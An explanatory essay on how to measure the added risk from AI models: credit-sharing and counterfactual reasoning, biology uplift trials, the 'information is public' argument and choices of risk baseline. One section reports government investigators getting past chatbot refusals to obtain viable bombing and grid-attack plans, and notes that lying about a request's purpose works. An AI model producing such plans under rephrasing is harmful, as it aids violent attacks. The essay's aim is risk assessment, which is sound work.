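Researchers have also proposed using Shapley values to divide credit among the web pages behind an AI answer, as in *MaxShapley* (2025). *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) argues that this discourages duplication, because each of many documents with the same information gets little credit. But an owner can still gain by making copies, even though each copy gets less. If A's developer releases an identical third model under another name, each model's share falls from 5 to 3.3, but the developer now has two of the three shares, for a total of 6.7.

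The credits also depend on who counts as a player. Each model gets 5 if the recipient already has the search result. If the search is a third player and the recipient starts with nothing, the total to divide is 30, and the search gets 6.7 and each model gets 11.7. Guo and colleagues note that their Shapley values for the features of deepfake videos account only for the features they recorded.

### Why a share of the credit is a poor guide to a decision

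Suppose A's developer is deciding whether to release it. The release changes the recipient's payoff by 0 if B is available either way, and by 10 if B will appear only if A does. The Shapley value of 5 matches neither case. It would be the right expected value only by coincidence, if the developer thought the two cases equally likely.

The difference between the world with someone's action and the world without it is usually called their counterfactual impact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that this measure gives strange results when several people contribute to an outcome, and recommends the Shapley value instead. But Derek Parfit had already described cases that count against choosing actions by shares of the credit. In one, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), any four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. Four are already going, and a fifth could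 either join them or save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, an equal share of the credit is 20 lives each, which is also each rescuer's Shapley value. That looks better than saving ten, but the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining saves no one extra and leaves the ten to die.

Dividing credit equally can also lead people to leave when they should stay. In another of Parfit's cases, only four people are available and all four are needed to save a hundred lives. Each one's share is 25 lives, so someone who could save fifty elsewhere would go, and the hundred would die. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer in both cases, because the fifth rescuer adds nothing, while all hundred lives depend on each of the four who are needed.

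The Shapley value makes more sense as a measure of bargaining position. Shapley describes a market in which a pair of gloves sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. If two people each have a right glove and a third has a left glove, the competitive price and leave-one-out value of a right glove are both zero. The Shapley value still gives each owner of a right glove about 17 cents. Shapley explains that people on the oversupplied side of a market have some power if they act together, for example by agreeing to hold some gloves back. Two developers with identical models are in a similar position, since they can make a difference only by acting together.

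### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is about a defence people often give for taking part in something bad. In one example, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. The argument is hard to accept because it would also excuse a hired killer or a torturer. But it is also hard to reject for anyone who thinks, as Glover does, that choices should be judged mainly by their consequences.

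Glover first separates cases where an act makes no difference from cases where the difference is too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits come to a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers are just as hungry as before, but none of them can notice the loss caused by any one bandit. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

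Glover applies the principle only where harm is a matter of degree and every act adds some. It doesn't cover elections, because a candidate wins outright whether by one vote or by a thousand, and a surplus vote adds nothing to the result. An identical second model is more like a surplus vote than a stolen bean, so the principle doesn't imply that each of the two models is responsible for half of the 10.

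Glover doesn't think it helps to give the common reply of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the scientist's act must include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that situation accepted, the outcome would be the same as if this one scientist did. Leaving out that kind of fact changes the answer, but it can lead to disaster, for example if a country disarms because universal disarmament would be good, but no other country follows.

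Glover himself replies by looking for side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do something useful instead, while the person who takes it may not have had a better use for their time. A refusal on principle can also influence colleagues, and it is easier to campaign against weapons research without working in it. Some effects build on themselves, as when a small party loses votes, looks less likely to win, and so loses more votes. Glover thinks side effects usually count against taking the job, but not always. For someone with no influence, a family to support and no other prospects, there might be no side effects that matter.

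Glover also considers the view, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He admires people who live by this but worries that they keep their own hands clean at other people's expense.

The arms trade still uses the scientist's defence. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, quotes a British foreign secretary who dismissed concerns about British tear gas in Hong Kong by saying the police could have bought it from the US. Christensen points out that an extra seller can make a difference by driving down the price, which lets a regime buy more weapons. He also distinguishes a seller who had good evidence beforehand that others would supply the same weapons from one who only found out afterwards. The second seller risked other people's lives and was lucky that the sale changed nothing.

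### Judging acts together

Parfit accepts that in some cases no single act makes a difference, but denies that this excuses anyone. In his example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither act changed whether the victim died. Someone who looks only at the effects of each act must conclude that neither shooter did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

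This needs a rule about who belongs to the group. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire played no part in the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. With two identical models, the group is both developers, and with ten, it is all ten developers. The rule is less clear when five people stand on the platform that needs four. Any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group doing good if they believe it is already large enough.

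One objection is that the harm done by a group doesn't determine what each member is responsible for. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) raises this objection and criticizes Parfit for assuming there is an easy way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one.

Parfit later rejected his appeal to sets of acts. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he writes that "the mistake was mine". He argues that two people can each act rightly, because each does the best they can given what the other does, and still act wrongly together, because together they could have done better. But only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so what someone ought to do depends on the likely effects of their own act. In the case of the shooters, he adds that it would be hard to be sure that either shot alone would have killed. If X has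 any doubt that Y's shot will kill, X's shot adds to the victim's risk of death, which is enough to make firing wrong.

The same reasoning applies to models. If there is a 10% chance that B will be gone next year, A has an expected value of 1 next year instead of zero. But this argument weakens quickly as the number of substitutes grows. With five other copies, each with an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Budolfson's similar point that people may know enough about the buffers in a supply chain to be confident that their own purchase won't matter. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that calculating expected value also fails to settle some other collective problems.

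### Which comparison fits which decision

A developer whose decision won't change what its rivals do should use the leave-one-out value. In the running example, this is zero for A, but only if everyone who loses A switches to B. If 100 of A's 1,000 users would go back to the search result instead, each of them loses 10, and A is worth an average of 1 per user. A second supplier may also add value by making the same answers cheaper, which brings in people who would not otherwise have paid for them.

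A developer whose choice affects its rivals has to compare everything that follows from releasing with everything that follows from holding back. This is Kagan's (2011) consequentialist test, which doesn't ask whether the act "caused" the harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B's developer will hold back if A's does, but B will certainly be released if A is. A's release then has an expected effect of 3. If B is coming anyway but would be a year behind, A's release is worth 10 per decision, but only during that year. If A's developer could persuade its rival to join an agreement to hold back, its choice affects the full 10. Some companies' safety policies already make their own safeguards depend partly on what competitors release, so assuming that rivals won't react could be a serious mistake.

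For a regulator who can act on both models, the relevant figure is their joint value of 10. A regulator who instead checks each model against a baseline that includes the other would find that each has a marginal value of zero, and would leave both on the market. This is fine if the answers are useful, but if the 10 is a harm, it is the wrong decision even though both assessments were correct.

The joint value is the right figure only for models the regulator can withdraw. If a third identical model is already on thousands of private computers, withdrawing A and B changes nothing for anyone willing to use the third. The regulator should then compare the current situation with one in which every model it can withdraw is gone and everything else remains. The difference could be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on how many people would switch to the third model.

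## What have trials against internet-only control groups found about misuse?

In the running example, two identical models add 10 because of the numbers chosen for it. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much real models help with a harmful task. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from having access to a model, compared with doing the same task using only other sources. The best-known public trials concern biology, where a single successful attack could kill very many people.

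Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group can use web sources, such as search engines, textbooks and videos, but no AI. The other group can use the same sources plus one or more AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who was in which group. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates how much the models improve performance beyond web sources alone.

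Researchers using this design don't have to list what participants know, because random assignment spreads that knowledge roughly evenly between the groups, and the control group can look up whatever it likes. But the trial measures the gain people actually get, which can be smaller than v(A|H), or even negative if a model leads them to search less or follow bad advice.

Volunteers in these trials do harmless laboratory tasks that need skills similar to those for building weapons, or they write plans and answer questions for experts to grade. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with only the internet. An OpenAI study that year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, found small improvements from GPT-4 that were also not significant.

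### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 77 could use the web and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants had only the web. The models ran without their safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

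The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't email or message anyone for help. In exit surveys, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

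The trial's five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. The task-by-task figures come from a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

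| Task | Succeeded with web only | Succeeded with web and models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

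The last row is based on only nine successes, five in one group and four in the other. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%.

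The models seem to have helped people get started and get further. Model users did better than the control group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, all but the last step of DNA assembly. They also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of model users and 63% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a significant result on the main measure would have been, because it is one of many comparisons and leaves out everyone who gave up.

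Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful source, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group, who couldn't use the models, became more convinced that the models would have helped.

In a survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted a much clearer result, with 12% of participants succeeding without models and 27% with them. The researchers had chosen the number of participants on similarly optimistic assumptions. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

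### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published evidence in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* against the idea that the models gave good advice and the novices were too clumsy to use it. They worked on a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

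The analysis focuses on DNA assembly, the one task where model users did worse than the control group. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This part needs no manual skill, so a good model ought to help most here.

The original trial counted 56 model users as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Judging by the notebooks, only 29 people made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

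The 41% probably overestimates what the others would have achieved with a good plan, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, more than half of the 60 model users who requested any materials ended up with a plan that could not work, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that model users made their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

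Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, at least for DNA assembly, but the control group might also have become better at the task, and a novice can misapply a correct answer.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which AI also gave wrong advice. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the web. In preparatory sessions with a different version of ChatGPT, which could use sound and video, the model kept telling people to press a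 red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed not to have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, four successes among ten people would favour the model group at least this much about one time in four. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes in total. The paper reports three for the control group, but the counts it gives (one success, then one more) add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

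### Larger gains on written tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done outside the laboratory. They used eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer computer-based problems, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

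Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the test sets also had scores from experts who could use the web but not AI, and the novices with models outscored the experts on three of them.

As in the British medical trial, the models often did even better when they answered alone, so a novice who copied their answers might have scored higher.

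A ratio of 4.16 is also compatible with low accuracy. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, puts accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. (The ratio of those figures is only 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model rather than from dividing the averages.) Several of the tests required picking out every correct statement from a list, and someone guessing on a list of ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. When the control group's accuracy is near zero, a modest gain produces a large ratio.

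The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between conditions on a fixed schedule rather than at random. A few participants found some of the questions published online. The control group had to choose a plain version of Google's results to avoid AI summaries, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some people used a chatbot elsewhere. They note that most of the people doing written tasks were hourly staff who had nothing to gain from cheating. Any AI use in the control group would have made the uplift look smaller than it was, so it can't explain the large result.

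### Trials with experts

AI developers also run trials before releasing a model, often with people who know much more biology. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. None had experience with biological weapons or defence. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

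| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but the card's text doesn't give the control group's average. The scores sometimes quoted for this comparison, 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without, aren't in the text either. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the control group's average as 0.27. The chart in the card also covers the earlier trial, which had its own control group of 11, so 0.37 and 0.27 may belong to different control groups. A score of 0.64 with the model would be 1.7 times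 the control average if that average was 0.37, and 2.4 times if it was 0.27.

Groups this small give noisy results. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with Opus 4.5, an older model, although the Opus 4.6 group had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four. The difference of 2.3 failures between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may therefore partly reflect noise. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic adds that a perfect one would still be hard to carry out.

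In June 2026, the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reported that in an exercise on chemical risks, non-experts with the model significantly outperformed non-experts with only the internet. For biology, Anthropic relied on exercises without an internet-only group. In one, three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists were each paired with someone skilled at using language models, and each pair designed a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders guessed that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

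Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. Both exercises suggest that a generalist with a model can nearly match a specialist with the same model. If the specialists would have been far ahead without AI, the model helped the generalists much more. But neither exercise included a group that had only the internet, so the size of that lead and the 72.5 days are both guesses.

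### Why did novices gain more on paper than in the laboratory?

Part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because the ratio has less room to rise when the control group already does well. In cell culture, 55% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if every model user had succeeded. For handling liquids, the maximum was 1.3. On the written tests, the control group got about 5% right, so the ratio could have reached 20. In percentage points, the gain on the written tests was about 12 (again using the blog post's figures), slightly less than the 14 points in cell culture. High control-group success doesn't explain the lack of a clear gain in the harder laboratory tasks, where between 7% and 18% of the control group succeeded and the models changed that by between −2 and +6 points.

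Some of this difference may be due to chance. The pooled laboratory estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, and the interval for the written tests starts at 2.63. The comparison is rough because the two measure different things, but the true effects could be much closer together than the estimates. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect in the laboratory, but that is no reason to think there was one.

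The most common explanation is that laboratory work is limited by manual skill and other know-how that people can't pick up from text. Some evidence supports this. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that they wanted to see the work done. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

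A limiting step only partly explains the results. Suppose that 30% of people with only the web make a workable plan, compared with 90% of people with a model, and that one in ten of those with a workable plan can carry it out. The success rate would then rise from 3% to 9%. The lack of manual skill keeps both rates low, and in groups of 76 there would be about two successes against seven, a difference that a trial could easily fail to distinguish from chance. But the model would have tripled the success rate. For the ratio to be near one, the model must also have failed to improve people's plans, or have improved them mainly for people who couldn't carry them out.

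The differences between tasks are also evidence that the barrier isn't purely manual. The models helped most with cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. They helped least with DNA assembly, which involves a lot of planning. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that the skills that take years are ones like diagnosing a failure nobody has documented. Those skills depend on judgment, so a good enough adviser might eventually supply some of them.

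Errors in the answers explain the result for DNA assembly better. The recount of the notebooks shows that many people started lab work with plans that couldn't work, after models had given them wrong advice about which plan to use. Someone using a model that is sometimes right on a written test gets credit for each correct answer, but a laboratory procedure needs every step to be right, so one wrong piece of advice can cancel the value of all the rest.

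The users' lack of skill probably reduced the benefit in both settings, so it can explain the gap between them only if laboratory work demands more of the user. That may well be true, because a person at the bench has to notice what has gone wrong and describe or photograph it before the model can help. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the eight-week trial, notes in an article for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that 40% of the model users never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Those checks covered only that one task and had wide margins of error.

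It is also unclear who gains most from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that uplift depends on the user's starting expertise. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this warning, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. So novices may gain the most from a model's correct answers but be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

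The age of the models can't explain the gap, because both trials used much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But their age does limit what we can conclude from either trial about newer models, which are better but not yet dependable in the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test built from raw experimental data, because tests based on images from published papers may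 not capture how ambiguous everyday results are.

### What a control group without AI can show

A trial that compares people who have several AI models with people who have none estimates the models' combined value. In the eight-week trial, participants could switch freely between all the leading models from three companies, so the result estimates what the whole set added to the web in mid-2025. It can't show what any one model added to the others, which could be almost nothing if they all gave much the same advice.

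A trial with an internet-only control group can't show how much a new model adds for someone who already has an older one. Anthropic's comparison between users of Mythos Preview and users of Opus 4.6 comes closer, although each group had only one of the two models. A control group without AI stays roughly the same from year to year, so researchers can repeat the trial to see whether total uplift is growing. This gets harder over time, though, because blocking chatbots doesn't remove the web pages they wrote.

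The control group also has fewer sources than someone outside a trial, who could write to an expert or post on a forum. Participants in the eight-week trial couldn't ask anyone a question. The trial overstates what the model adds if an expert would have given the same advice, and understates it if an expert would have caught the model's mistakes. Because the laboratory came fully equipped, the trial also doesn't test whether a model helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

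An average over student volunteers may also be a poor guide to the few people who would attempt an attack, who might be more persistent, have more training, or work in a team. A model that doesn't help most novices could still supply the one thing a partly trained person lacks, and a trial of 153 beginners would not detect it. Conversely, a large gain on written questions doesn't show that anyone could carry out what they had written.

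Adding a third group with older models would show what newer ones contribute. METR puts the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million and says most of this is fixed, so adding another model for the participants to use is fairly easy. Adding a separate group for each model is harder because it needs more people. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, a trial needs roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as this one had. An easier task would need fewer people, but it may be too easy to show what a model adds. In the Los Alamos pilot, most of the control group might have finished without a model if they had had enough attempts.

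Such trials also take a long time. Setting up this one took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. This would work for a company that can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, but the results would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

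## Does public availability show that a model adds little risk?

Few decisions about AI models can wait for another eight-week laboratory trial. People who want a quicker answer often argue that a model adds little risk of misuse because the information it provides is already public. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The information in the model's answer is public.
2. Someone planning harm would find and understand that information without the model.
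3. They would then act in the same way, and as successfully, as they would have done with the model's answer.

If all three premises are true, the answer has no marginal value to the attacker. But people who make this argument usually give evidence only for the first premise, even though the marginal value depends on what a particular attacker knows or would look up.

### Where each premise can fail

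The first premise can be true of every sentence in an answer but false of the answer as a whole. Suppose the web has ten different sets of instructions for repairing a boiler, and only one of them works. Someone who picks a set at random succeeds 10% of the time. An AI that picks the working set 80% of the time raises their success rate to 80%, even though it gives them only public text. The AI adds the knowledge of which set to trust, and that knowledge may not be written down anywhere.

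It is also easy to overestimate how public information is. Someone who checks an AI answer against the web can search for its exact terms, but an attacker without the AI would have to start without knowing them.

The second premise can fail because some people won't make the effort to search or can't understand what they find. It can also fail when almost everything is easy to find. Suppose a task needs 12 separate facts, all public, and someone searching alone has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all 12 is only 28%. If a model raises the chance for each fact to 99%, the chance of finding all 12 rises to 89%. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would correctly conclude that the model adds little to each, but could easily miss that it triples the chance of getting the full set.

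This premise is most plausible for trained attackers, who know what to look for. Others do turn to AI. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. This doesn't show whether they would have acted differently without it.

The third premise leaves out the time a model can save. Suppose that each week 5% of the people still preparing an attack give up, run out of money or get caught. If preparation takes 12 weeks, 54% of them finish. If a model cuts preparation to one week, 95% finish, even though all of them could have found the same information without it.

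A chatbot can also lower the risk, because an attacker who uses it instead of a library may be easier to catch. A person reading library books leaves few traces, but a company that runs a chatbot can monitor conversations, block users and alert the police. This doesn't apply to a model that the attacker has downloaded and runs privately.

Sometimes all three premises hold. For example, a model that gives the boiling point of a common solvent adds nothing for anyone with a reference book. But the uplift trials show that we can conclude little from the first premise alone. In those trials, models helped people with web access do much better on written biology tests and had no clear effect in the laboratory.

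### Two older disputes about public facts

The same question came up with nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, started the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified information, and gave them basic computing and technical support. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

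The experiment is good evidence for the first premise, and for the second in the case of trained physicists who are paid to work on the problem for several years. It provides little evidence about people without that training. Even the physicists could have benefited from help, since an adviser who told them only public facts could have saved them a year or two. Someone with a design would also still have to get the materials and build the weapon.

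The second dispute went to court in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had written it using unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine argued that publication could add nothing to what was already public. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous once someone selected and combined them.

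Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He thought some of the article's concepts weren't public, but added that even with public information, the author had needed skill to tell what was relevant and to ask the right questions. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar content, so no higher court decided whether assembling public facts adds anything.

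Both sides had a point, because they had different readers in mind. If one journalist could assemble the article in months, a foreign government's physicists presumably could too, so the article would help them little. But far more people could read the article than could have written it. The lawsuit probably added information too, by showing that the government took the article's contents seriously. Such confirmation helps anyone who can't judge which of several public accounts is right.

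### A framework for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely discussed attempt to make such comparisons systematic. It concerns open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that these models add beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

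The framework has six parts. An analyst who applied it to scam emails written for particular employees would have to:

1. identify the threat, including who the scammers are, what resources they have and how they would use a model;
2. establish how much of this fraud already happens without open models;
3. list the existing defences, such as spam filters;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the fraud that gets past those defences;
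5. ask how easily defenders could adapt, possibly with the help of AI;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running a model will fall.

The argument for including web search in the comparison is that researchers can otherwise disagree about a model's risk only because they use different baselines. One researcher observes that open models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and concludes that the models are dangerous. Another concludes that they are not, because the same information is on the internet, though the two may agree about everything the models can do.

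The framework doesn't always lead to the conclusion that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues identify new risks, including models adapted to produce sexual images of particular people without their consent. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police. The existing defence might work against each image but not against so many, so an analyst who asked only whether such material already existed would miss the problem.

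Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but can't by itself show that open models add risk. The six gaps aren't evidence of safety either, because a study without a comparison is consistent with both a large marginal risk and none. The survey dates from 2024, before the larger uplift trials and today's models.

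### Four chatbots and four attack plans

A recent government test has the same gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios. Two chatbots produced plans for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques.

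The investigators checked the results through their own research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged all four plans viable. The plans did contain mistakes. One had roads in the wrong place, according to the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but argues that the chatbots are a concern because they turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is close to the government's argument against *The Progressive*, but adds an estimate of the time saved. If the estimate is right, the third premise is false even though the first is true.

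But the claim about time saved is the least supported part of the case. GAO's summary of its methods doesn't mention having people try to make the same plans with only a search engine, and it doesn't explain where the figure of weeks or months comes from. A direct test would have had a second team make plans using web search, with the same experts judging them. Without that comparison, the exercise is much better evidence that safeguards can fail than that the chatbots made an attack more likely.

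The test also can't show how often the safeguards fail, because the investigators tested each chatbot only once, as ABC News reports. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and told the investigators that about a third had received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted, and a high refusal rate offers little protection against someone who can keep rephrasing the request.

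All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings and objected to the comparison between models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, described its continuing work on safety. In the replies that Mascaro quotes, no company argues that the information was already publicly available, although they could easily have cited GAO's own statement that it wasn't new.

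### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A developer can compare its new model with web search or, once many models are available, with the models people already have. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

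Suppose two companies take turns releasing models until there are ten. Each new model is a little more useful to attackers than the last and adds one point to the yearly risk of some disaster, so the ten together add ten points. The company that releases the tenth could report any of the following figures:

| What the company compares its model with | Added risk it reports |
|---|---|
| The ninth model, from its rival | 1 |
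| Its own previous model, the eighth | 2 |
| The four models that existed in some earlier year | 6 |
| A world without AI models | 10 |

All four figures are correct. Suppose both companies have promised extra safeguards for any model that adds three points or more. None of the ten releases needs the safeguards if the baseline is the latest model, but the third and every later release do if the baseline is pre-AI. The post-AI figure also depends on how often the companies release models. If they had made the same progress in two releases instead of ten, each would have added five points and needed the safeguards. A company can therefore stay under such a threshold indefinitely by making each release a smaller improvement.

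Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe compared with the last while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that developers state their baseline clearly, share more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it gets too high.

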